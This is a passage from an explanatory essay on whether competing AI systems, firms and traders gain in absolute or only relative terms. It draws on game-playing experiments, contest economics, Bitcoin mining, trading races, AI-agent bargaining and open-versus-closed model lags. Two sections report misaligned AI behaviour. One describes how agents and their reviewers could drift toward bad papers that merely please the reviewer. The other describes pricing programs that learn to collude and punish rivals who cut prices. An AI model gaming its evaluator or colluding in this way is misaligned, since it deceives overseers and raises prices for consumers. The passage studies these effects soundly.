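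Co-evolution often produces no steady progress. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved small robots as predators and prey. They reported in *Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots* (1998) that a simple strategy that suited the current opponent and was easy to change sometimes did better than a complex one that worked against many opponents.

The best-known later example is the hide-and-seek experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). Teams of hiders and seekers played in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. The seekers then learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

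A series of new tricks doesn't prove that the agents became more capable in general, even if it looks like escalation. To test this, Baker and colleagues gave the agents five separate tasks, such as remembering where objects were or building to a plan. Agents with hide-and-seek experience learned faster and ended up better than both comparison groups on three of the five, but the gains were modest. Competition had improved the agents' abilities somewhat in absolute terms, but most of the improvement was specific to the game.

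### Programs that fight for memory

A recent experiment has a much better fixed yardstick. *Digital Red Queen*, by Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), used Core War, a programming game from 1984. (This is not the Kumar who studied big worlds.) Players write short programs, called warriors, that share one circular memory of 8,000 cells. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can overwrite any cell, including each other's code, and a warrior dies when it has no working processes left. Warriors typically scatter deadly instructions through memory, make many copies of themselves, or search for the enemy before striking.

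The experiment scored warriors by how long they survived and how few others survived with them. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over the battle's length, and the warriors alive at each moment split that moment's points. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, both get half a point for the first half and the survivor gets a full point for the second, so the survivor scores 1.5 and its opponent scores 0.5.

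The system starts with a single warrior and, in the first round, evolves a new one to defeat it. In each later round, it evolves another to defeat all the earlier champions together. Within a round, OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly rewrites existing warriors. The system sorts the results by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best warrior of each kind. A weak but unusual warrior can therefore survive and become the starting point for a strong one. When Kumar and colleagues removed this sorting, the evolved warriors were considerably worse.

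They began with single rounds, each aimed at one human-written warrior. Here is how the results compare on 294 human-written opponents:

| Warriors | Share of the 294 |
|---|---|
| One warrior straight from the language model | 1.7% beaten |
| The best of eight such attempts, counted together | 22.1% beaten |
| All the evolved specialists, counted together | 89.1% beaten, 96.3% beaten or tied |
| One evolved specialist, on average | 27.9% beaten or tied |

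As a group, the specialists could counter nearly every opponent, but each had learned to beat only one and was vulnerable to the rest. A specialist's score against its training opponent greatly overstated how strong it was overall.

Kumar and colleagues then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting warriors. They measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors that it could beat or tie. Average generality rose over the rounds, although the system never trained against the human-written warriors. Those warriors did not change, so the rise is a gain in absolute capability. One evolved warrior beat 80 per cent of the 317 and beat or tied about 85 per cent.

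The champions of separate runs became more alike in how they performed against each human program, while their code stayed as varied as before. This suggests that Core War has a general-purpose way of playing that many different programs can carry out. The convergence was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs.

Cycles still occurred, in which one champion beat a second, the second beat a third and the third beat the first. Training each new warrior against up to ten earlier champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of these cycles by 77 per cent. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. A player who has to beat only the last opponent can keep moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, but one who has to do well against all three gains nothing by repeating the cycle.

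In Digital Red Queen, each new warrior gets a full round of evolution to defeat earlier champions, which are frozen and cannot respond. This design gives the newest program an advantage, so the experiment doesn't show that relative standing stays constant. The challenge also changes less with each round, because when there are ten opponents, the latest addition is only a tenth of the opposition. The experiment didn't give both sides increasing compute either, and larger language models made no significant difference in preliminary trials. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many agents adapt to each other at the same time, which would be a closer test of the Red Queen argument.

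### Spinning tops and Go

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) offered an explanation for why remembering old opponents should lead to general improvement rather than just a larger collection of tricks. They picture the strategies of a game as a spinning top standing on its point. Height represents overall skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat each other in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where complete beginners have little variety, wide in the middle, where there are many cycles, and narrow again as play approaches perfection.

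In this picture, a player can learn to beat one opponent of middling skill without becoming more skilled overall, but has to improve to beat a varied group that covers the full range of strategies at that level. The Red Queen argument would then be most misleading at middling skill levels, where rivals can constantly adapt to each other without getting any better.

Go programs should be near the narrow end, because they learned through self-play to play far better than any human. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, and was trained with less than 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

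The attacker was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it, yet it beat KataGo, which beats human players. It tricked KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. A strong amateur on the research team learned the trick and used it to win without a computer's help.

The attack on KataGo is a serious problem for the premise that only the ratio of compute matters. With the exponent that Jones measured in Hex, a player with 14 per cent of its opponent's training compute should win about 7 games in 100, but the attacker won 97. It could do this because all its training went into beating one frozen opponent, whose network it could consult, while KataGo had trained to beat copies of itself. The result fits the matching-pennies theorems in spirit, since a rival that studies a program can exploit its unnoticed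 regularities. It also shows that exploitability can stay high while ratings and absolute capability both rise.

KataGo was frozen too, so one could object that a real rival would adapt. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They examined three defences:

- training on positions that people had constructed to show the weakness
- many rounds of alternating training, in which the attacker and the defender took turns to improve
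- replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one

Some of the defences worked against attacks that researchers already knew about, but none withstood an attacker trained afresh against the new defender. Most of the new attacks were again variations on the ring. The alternating version is the closest these experiments come to a true arms race. The defender improved in each round, but a new attacker could still beat it, so whoever moved last tended to win. In a contest like this, relative standing swings back and forth, and an average over many rounds would hide the swings.

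### Agents and their evaluators

Improvement can also come from a moving target that is not a rival. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the code of AI agents and keeps the versions that do well. Similar systems score their agents against a fixed test, but in this one the evaluators improve too. For example, one agent might write scientific papers while another reviews them.

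The search runs in epochs. During each epoch, the current reviewer stays fixed, so every writer is judged by the same standard. Meanwhile, the system develops new reviewers and tests them against human decisions on real papers. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer replaces the current one only if it scores higher on that test. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because the old and new scores measure different things.

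Without the human decisions, writers and reviewers would have only each other to go by, and could drift towards bad papers that please the reviewers. In one run, the system also collected machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted, and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The reviewer from the comparison system accepted machine-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. The new reviewer accepted both at similar rates and still agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions, though the comparison reviewer was more accurate overall.

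The agents also improved by outside measures. In a revised version of the work that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best coding agent solved 82.1 per cent of new programming tasks, against 75.0 per cent for an agent from a search with a fixed evaluator. A panel of four automated reviewers accepted the best writer's papers 40.5 per cent of the time, against 21.8 per cent. One of the four was the system's own reviewer, but the other three also preferred the new writer. On mathematical proofs, the best agent scored 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a human-designed program. Without the system's own grader on the panel, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08, which is no real difference.

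The score curves look like a Red Queen race because the agents' scores drop whenever a stricter evaluator takes over and then climb again, but part of each drop comes from the scoring rule. The system ranks an agent by a cautious estimate of its success rate, which is lower when there is less evidence. Eight successes in ten trials give an estimate of about 53 per cent, while 80 in 100 give more than 70 per cent. Deleting old scores therefore lowers the estimate even if the agent and the standard haven't changed.

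The evaluators are not rivals in the Red Queen sense. A reviewer is kept for agreeing with human judges, and it loses nothing when a writer produces a good paper. Only the rule about rejecting earlier machine-written papers puts the two in conflict. Iacob and colleagues show that an improving standard can drive absolute growth, but an agent facing such a standard can gain without anyone else losing.

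### Where both halves of the pattern appear

Rivals do sometimes improve in absolute terms while their relative standing stays roughly constant. The clearest case is self-play between similar programs, such as Jones's Hex agents before they reach perfect play. The early races between bacteria and phages in rich broth nearly fit this pattern, since both sides keep improving and adapting to each other. In hide-and-seek, the two teams took turns having the advantage, and their general abilities grew only a little.

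The infection rate in the pond stayed level, but the pond showed no growth in general strength. Digital Red Queen reports such growth, but nobody measured how its programs ranked against rivals that could adapt in response. In Go, standing depended heavily on which programs had trained against which opponents, and a small amount of compute aimed at beating one opponent outweighed a large amount spent on general strength.

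In the cases that fit the argument, neither side runs out of ways to counter the other, and neither has to give up old skills to gain new ones. Cheaper compute could plausibly help with both conditions, which makes escalation more likely than the pond case suggests. It would not by itself make the two sides' stakes equal, and in Go it did not remove the weaknesses that self-play had left.

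## Markets in which competitors share the same technology

In the Hex experiment, Jones decided how much compute each player had. Firms decide for themselves, so a firm could respond to cheaper compute by buying the same amount as before and keeping the savings. If its rival bought more, the premise that their compute grows at the same rate would be false. Economists can work out when a firm would choose not to buy more, because a contest success function also determines how much compute is worth buying.

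### Choosing how much compute to buy

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth V, and each can buy as much compute as it likes at a cost of c per unit. One firm buys x units and the other buys y. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total, as in a raffle. The first firm's expected profit is

V · x / (x + y) − c · x

The firm should keep buying until one more unit adds only as much to its expected winnings as it costs. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives

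V · y / (x + y)² = c

The firms are identical, so in equilibrium they buy the same amount. With y = x, the left side becomes V/(4x), and therefore

x = V / (4c)

Each firm spends c · x = V/4, wins half the time and makes an average profit of V/2 − V/4 = V/4. If the unit cost c halves, both firms buy twice as much compute, and their spending, odds and profits stay the same.

With a prize of $100 and a cost of $1 per unit of compute, each firm buys 25 units and earns $25 on average. If the cost fell to 50 cents and both firms stayed at 25 units, each would earn $37.50, so both would gain if neither expanded. But if one stays at 25, the other does best by buying about 46. It then wins 65 per cent of the time and earns $42, while the firm that held back earns $23. In equilibrium both buy 50 units and earn $25 again. The Red Queen argument assumes that rivals' compute grows equally, and here that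 follows from the firms' own choices.

If the firms pay different costs, c₁ and c₂, each has its own condition:

V · y / (x + y)² = c₁ and V · x / (x + y)² = c₂

Dividing the first by the second gives y/x = c₁/c₂, so the first firm wins with probability

x / (x + y) = c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

Only the ratio of the costs matters. For a prize of $100:

| Cost per unit for each firm | First firm wins | Each firm spends | Profits |
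|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | 67% | $22 | $44 and $11 |
| $0.50 and $1 | 67% | $22 | $44 and $11 |
| $0.50 and $2 | 80% | $16 | $64 and $4 |

Both firms always spend the same amount of money, but the one with cheaper compute gets more of it. When the gap in their compute costs widens, both spend less, because the weaker firm has less reason to compete and the stronger one therefore faces less competition.

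Dimitri (2017), in *Bitcoin Mining as a Contest*, solves the same problem for any number of competitors. In one example, three miners have unit costs of 3, 4 and 5, which give them a half, a third and a sixth of the computing power. If the first miner cuts its cost to ½, the third miner can no longer make a profit and leaves. If all three costs fell sixfold instead, all three miners would stay and keep their shares. A larger prize would not keep the third miner in the market after the first miner's cut, because whether a miner can compete depends only on how its cost compares with the others'.

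Total spending also rises with the number of competitors. In Dimitri's model, n miners with equal costs each make a profit of 1/n² of the prize, so ten miners together spend nine-tenths of the prize competing for it. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) notes that if anyone can enter at the same cost, total spending equals the whole prize.

These results carry over to contests in which compute counts for more or less than in a raffle. With exponent r, two equal firms each spend rV/4 whatever the cost of compute, if r is no more than 2. At the exponent Jones measured for Hex, about 1.28, each firm would spend 32 per cent of the prize. At the exponent of 0.55 for Connect Four, each would spend 14 per cent.

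But the result changes if both firms can fail, as in the patent race against Nature. Suppose the prize is a discovery worth $100 and Nature's effort is fixed at 30 units. When compute costs $1 per unit, each firm buys about 21 units and succeeds 29 per cent of the time. At 50 cents, each buys about 47 units and succeeds 38 per cent of the time, and its expected profit rises from $8 to $14, even though neither firm has gained on the other. Cheaper compute leaves profits unchanged only if the prize is fixed and one of the firms always wins it.

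### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin's designer built both of these conditions into its rules. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose users share one public ledger, and miners compete to add the next block of transactions to it. A miner runs the block's data through a hash function, which turns any input into a number that looks random. If the number is below a target, the miner wins newly created bitcoins. If not, the miner changes part of the block and tries again. Skill doesn't help, so a miner's expected share of the blocks equals its share of the network's hash rate, which is the number of attempts all miners make per second.

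If that were the only rule, faster machines would find blocks faster and miners as a group would earn more bitcoins. To prevent this, the software changes the difficulty after every 2,016 blocks. Cook (2026), in *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, explains that 2,016 is the number of blocks in two weeks at one every ten minutes. If they took less than two weeks, the next 2,016 will be harder to find. D-Central's *Bitcoin Difficulty History* gives the relationship that holds when blocks arrive on schedule:

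hash rate = difficulty × 2³² / 600

A miner needs difficulty × 2³² attempts on average to find a block, and ten minutes is 600 seconds.

The table compares two dates almost eleven years apart. The 2016 hash rate comes from Lopp's *Bitcoin: 2016 in Review*, and the formula gives the difficulty for that date. The 2026 figures come from BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026).

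| | Start of 2016 | 27 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hash rate (attempts per second) | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.04 × 10²¹ |
| Difficulty | 104 billion | 145 trillion |
| Intended time between blocks | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Share of a miner making 10¹⁵ attempts per second | 0.13% | 0.0001% |
| That miner's average wait for a block | 5 days | 20 years |

A miner needed about 1,400 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2016 to keep its share. Few people would wait twenty years for a block, so small miners join pools that pay them for their expected share. At the 2026 difficulty, the miner in the table would expect 0.00043 bitcoins a day, worth about $26 at the time, before electricity and fees.

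In the two weeks before 27 November 2026, for example, miners had more computing power than the difficulty allowed for, and together they found a block every 9 minutes and 18 seconds, or 155 a day instead of 144. The rule then raised the difficulty by 7.61 per cent, and the extra blocks stopped. A miner that had changed nothing could now expect to find 7.08 per cent fewer blocks than the day before.

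A miner that added no machines in 2014 would have lost almost 97 per cent of its income in bitcoins, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin's 'Difficult' Past*. By contrast, difficulty fell in 2021, when China banned mining and many machines were shut down. The largest single fall in difficulty on D-Central's list is 27.94 per cent, which gives every remaining miner 39 per cent more bitcoins for the same work.

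Bitcoin miners made far more attempts as their technology improved, as the contest model predicts. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (Song and Aste, 2020) estimates that the energy needed per attempt fell about thirty-thousand-fold in ten years. If miners had kept making the same number of attempts, their energy bill would have almost disappeared. But the number of attempts rose ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2020, and the minimum energy bill rose from about $3 a day to more than $4 million a day.

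The title of that paper refers to the cost of mining relative to the value of the transactions on the network, which also grew enormously. Song and Aste found no trend in this ratio. It averaged 0.14 per cent, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.4 per cent even without the highest and lowest tenth of days. Their estimate assumes that every miner always owned the most efficient machine on the market, and it leaves out the price of the machines.

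Under the contest model, spending should follow the reward, and the evidence for this is better. In *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining*, Prat and Walter (2021) accurately forecast the network's computing power from bitcoin's dollar exchange rate and found that miners put a significant share of their rewards into equipment. Over short periods, however, computing power follows the price less closely. In early November 2026, bitcoin's price fell from about $81,000 to $64,000 and the mining difficulty dropped by 9.13 per cent. Over the next two weeks the price fell further, yet computing power rose.

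Bitcoin is the clearest real example of the Red Queen pattern, but it is weak evidence that the pattern is common, because its designer wrote a rule that cancels any general increase in computing power and few other markets have such a rule.

### A race measured in milliseconds

The speed race between trading firms arises because the same thing often trades in two places. SPY is a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500 index, and ES is a futures contract on that index that trades in Chicago. Their prices move together almost perfectly over an hour but not over a millisecond, because news that has moved one price has not yet moved the other. A firm that sees ES rise can sell ES and buy SPY before SPY catches up.

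Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, looked for these openings in records accurate to the millisecond. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the median opening lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011. Firms had become much faster at closing the openings, but the profit in each stayed about the same because it depends on how far the two prices drift apart when news arrives, which the firms' speed doesn't change. In the contest model, this corresponds to better technology with a fixed prize V.

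The firms' profits after costs may have changed even though the prize was constant. The price records don't show what each firm spent on cables and microwave towers, or which firms lost. Light also needs about 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to the exchanges near New York, and no route can be faster than that. Once every firm is close to this limit, further spending on the route can help very little, much as extra compute doesn't help two perfect Hex players.

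Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied the messages that trading firms sent to the London Stock Exchange. These messages include attempts to trade or to cancel an offer that arrived too late, which ordinary market data omit because they record only trades and open offers. The messages can therefore be used to identify races, in which several firms try to take or cancel the same offer almost simultaneously and some of them fail.

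Races occurred about once a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. They most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20 per cent of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half a tick, where a tick is the smallest step by which a price can change. But Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. They act like a tax of 0.5 basis points, or 50 cents on a trade of $10,000.

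Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of race wins and losses. So the fastest firms mostly race each other, and each often loses, as one would expect of rivals with similar technology. The data cover a few weeks in 2015, which is too short to show whether the six firms' ranking stayed the same as their equipment improved.

Budish and colleagues blame the race on the exchange's practice of handling orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. They propose collecting orders and matching them in an auction, for example every tenth of a second. A firm one millisecond faster than its rival would then gain from its speed only if news arrived in the last millisecond before an auction, which would happen one time in a hundred. The firms would have to compete on price instead. The exchange could therefore shrink the prize that keeps the race going without any change in the firms' technology.

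### Why some profit has to remain

Competition between fast, well-informed traders can't eliminate trading profits altogether if information is costly, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz explained in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, because everyone could infer the results from prices for free. But if nobody did research, prices wouldn't reflect the information it would uncover, and the first trader to pay for some would make a profit. In equilibrium, some traders pay for information, and prices stay just inaccurate enough for their trading profits to cover the cost.

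In their model, a trader can pay c to learn part of what determines a share's return. The others see only the price, and random changes in the supply of shares keep them from working out exactly what the informed traders know. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the two groups must be equally well off, or traders would switch from one to the other. This gives

(variance of the return given the price) / (variance given the information) = e^(2ac)

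Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and c is the cost of the information. If a · c is 0.05, traders who rely on the price face 10.5 per cent more variance than those who bought the information. If the cost halves, the gap shrinks to 5.1 per cent, and as the cost approaches zero, the price becomes as informative as the research.

Part of this fits the Red Queen argument. However cheap research becomes, informed traders are no better off than the others after paying for it. But the traders who buy no research also face less uncertainty, because the price reflects what their rivals have learned. For them, rivals with more compute make the environment easier to understand. The argument's first premise can therefore fail even in a market with very capable rivals.

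The same reasoning does not easily justify the profits of the speed race. Grossman and Stiglitz's informed traders find information that the price would otherwise not reflect, whereas the winner of a race in London acts on news a few millionths of a second before rivals who also have it.

### Bargaining between AI agents

AI agents have begun to bargain with each other, so researchers can test whether a stronger model still helps when the other side has one too. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which 69 of the company's employees bought and sold personal belongings through AI agents. An agent interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a chat channel, and the people could not intervene.

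Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everyone in two of the runs. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants later exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. In one case, the same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. In the mixed runs, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. People with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage and rated their deals just as fair.

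An Opus seller got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid an estimated $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If the two effects simply add up, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides raises the price by only 23 cents. Almost the whole advantage cancels out, which is consistent with the Red Queen argument. This is an inference, because Anthropic didn't run a market with only Haiku agents. It did report an average price of $24.18 for deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. That gap is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, so the two groups of deals probably involved somewhat different goods. The estimates could also be too high if Opus was better at picking which deals to pursue.

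The effects need not cancel in other markets. *Project Deal* found similar advantages for buyers and sellers, but in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), the choice of model mattered significantly more for the seller than for the buyer. Larger versions of Qwen, a family of language models, got better deals in both roles, against each other and against DeepSeek-R1. If capability helps sellers more than buyers, equal improvement on both sides raises prices, just as equal improvement does not cancel out in a contest with unequal exponents.

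*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports an even more lopsided contest. In 1,049 games, one agent held something, such as a budget, and another tried to get it. Every agent played every other in both roles, so the influence of each side could be measured separately. The holder had far more influence, at 22 per cent to the requester's 4 per cent, even when the agents most likely to exaggerate the difference were excluded. How often an agent refused on the first turn also predicted how much it lost overall. Firm refusal, which takes little compute, may therefore protect an agent from a much more capable rival in this setting.

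Understanding the other side better doesn't guarantee an advantage. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), some agents were told what their negotiating partner wanted. The agents modelled those preferences accurately from early on but did not reliably get better deals. They would concede something the other side valued without asking for something they valued in return, and the opening offers largely determined the final agreement. These agents lacked a way to use what they knew. More compute might fix that, but a more accurate model of the rival would not.

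In all of these settings, one side can gain without the other losing. When two agents fail to agree on a deal that would benefit both, both lose. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining between firms in a supply chain and compared the agents with ideally rational negotiators, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both. More capable models realized more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off than no deal. So if both firms get better models, both can gain, even if neither gets a larger share.

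Still, a more capable opponent can make the bargaining itself harder. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark based on business-school negotiation exercises, relies on this to keep ranking models as they improve, whereas a fixed set of questions stops working once they can all answer it.

### When rivals stop racing

The two firms in the contest model would both earn more if neither expanded when compute became cheaper. Bitcoin's anonymous designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, sought similar restraint in 2009, when miners still used ordinary processors, by asking them for a "gentleman's agreement" to put off switching to graphics cards for as long as possible. According to Bitcoin Magazine, they switched anyway. Anyone could join the network, and the other miners had no way to punish someone who broke the agreement.

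A few firms that watch each other's prices can more easily avoid undercutting one another. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs can learn to do this without communicating. In their simulated market, two firms set prices simultaneously in each round. Each used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the long-run profit expected from each price in each situation. The programs chose between 15 prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. A program usually picked the price with the highest entry for the current situation, sometimes tried a random one, and updated the table with the result.

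Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 100 per cent is the profit if both firms acted as a single monopolist. The programs typically reached 70 to 90 per cent. To find out what sustained the high prices, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, which made undercutting unprofitable, and both returned to the high price over the next several rounds. With three or four firms, profits were lower on this scale but still well above the competitive level.

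In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a financial market in which programs had private information about an asset and learned how aggressively to trade on it. Aggressive trading moves the price and reveals the information, so the programs earn more as a group if they all trade cautiously. When there was little random trading by others, the programs could detect from the price that a rival had become more aggressive, and punished it. When there was a lot of random trading, they became cautious because a program that traded aggressively and had bad luck would rarely try it again. If every program makes this mistake, they all earn more than they would under competition, and prices reveal less of their private information.

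The most obvious objection is that this kind of learning is slow. Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and a firm that changed its price once a day would need almost 1,400 years to complete half a million rounds. Firms could train their programs in simulations first, but each program would then have to compete against a real rival that had trained separately.

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel question whether Q-learning is a realistic way to set prices, and whether the high prices in the simulations amount to collusion, since programs that learn badly can also get stuck at high prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes report support for this concern in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022). A standard Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it charged.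 When they let the programs also work out what they would have earned at other prices, prices fell to around the competitive level.

So at least some of these truces depend on the programs' limits. A program with more compute could consider more alternatives, discover that undercutting is profitable and restart the race. But where the threat of punishment sustains high prices, more compute could help each firm notice a rival's price cut sooner, which would make undercutting less attractive.

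There is also some evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there. They had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how the stations set prices. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one seemed to have adopted the software, but rose substantially if both had. This is the reverse of the contest for a fixed prize, in which a firm gains when only it has the better technology and loses that gain when its rival catches up.

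## Who gets cheaper compute and who does not

Rivals keep pace only if cheaper compute reaches all of them at about the same time. The biggest AI developers get it at nearly the same time, and smaller ones get it some months later. A person or public office without an AI system gains nothing directly when chips get cheaper. Some of the hardest things in an agent's environment, such as an unproved theorem, are not rivals and do not get harder as compute gets cheaper.

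### What has become cheaper

The research organisation Epoch AI measured how fast the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 33 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly and cost $37.50 per million tokens, the word fragments by which developers charge. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 answered 53 per cent correctly for $0.12 per million tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold per year. Across all the tests and performance levels it studied, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold per year. The data end in early 2025, and Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

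*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. If both trends held for five years, a fixed budget would buy 23 times as many economy tokens but only 9 times as many mid-tier ones. Two firms with equal budgets can therefore see their compute grow at different rates if they use different classes of model.

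Harder tasks may also get cheaper more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of a given level of performance fell rapidly, but they point out that much of the progress on advanced tests came from models that cost more to run.

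A falling price for a fixed capability mostly helps buyers whose task stays the same. A firm translating its manuals can buy last year's quality for a fraction of last year's price, but one trying to outbid a trading program has to match whatever that program runs on today.

### Developers against each other

The leading developers do seem to be in a Red Queen race, since their models have improved but no company has taken a lasting lead. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI held first place in the autumn of 2025 with a score of 150. Google took the lead in November, OpenAI regained it in December, Google took it again in February 2026, and OpenAI was back in front in March. By late April the best score was 159, and Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models within about four points of it, a difference smaller than the uncertainty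 in most of the scores.

The gap is wider between closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI measured this gap for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They took the best open model available that day and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier, or six months earlier if the open model had to score higher than the older one. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

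The average gap in score between open and closed models was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and the leading developers of closed models don't always release their best models.

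Government testers have also measured the lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at these tasks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open model DeepSeek V4 in five domains, including mathematics and software engineering, and put it about 8 months behind the leading American models.

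### From a lag to a ratio

A lag in months can be converted into a ratio of compute. Suppose every developer's compute grows fivefold a year, so that the leader has C · 5ᵗ after t years. A follower that is four months behind has what the leader had a third of a year earlier, which is C · 5^(t − 1/3). Dividing one by the other gives

5^(1/3) ≈ 1.71

The time t cancels, so a constant lag under steady exponential growth gives a constant ratio, as the premise about growth rates requires. In a ratio contest with r = 1, the leader wins 1.71/2.71 of the time, or about 63 per cent, every year.

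| Open models compared with closed ones | Source | Lag in months | Ratio at fivefold growth | Leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General index, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| General index, early 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Five domains, DeepSeek V4 | CAISI | 8 | 2.9 | 75% |
| Computer security, most of 2025 | AISI | 6 to 10 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 69 to 79% |
| Computer security, mid-2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 | 1.7 to 2.6 | 63 to 72% |

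The last column is only an illustration, because nobody knows the exponent for competition between AI developers. But the lags have stayed within the same year, which somewhat supports the premise.

They don't show that the two sides own similar amounts of hardware. Epoch AI's table also includes estimates of training compute, and the largest runs belong to a few closed developers. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Chinese company Moonshot trained the open model Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, an eleventh as many. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it. xAI's Grok 4 used about 120 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out five months later and scored only one point lower.

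Epoch AI labels the figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be badly wrong for the true ratio to be near 1.7. The 1.7 figure probably measures hardware and methods together. Followers make up for much of their hardware shortage by training more efficiently, perhaps partly because the leaders have already shown what works. In the contest formulas, this efficiency multiplies a player's compute, so the odds stay fixed only if hardware times efficiency grows at the same rate on both sides, and falling chip prices alone don't ensure that.

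Open models are also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the price of one attempt with Claude buys about 45 with DeepSeek. Extra attempts help when each has some chance of success, as in the contest for the highest random number. They help much less when the task is too hard for the model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the leading closed models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3, a newer open model, did so in none.

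### What would widen the lag

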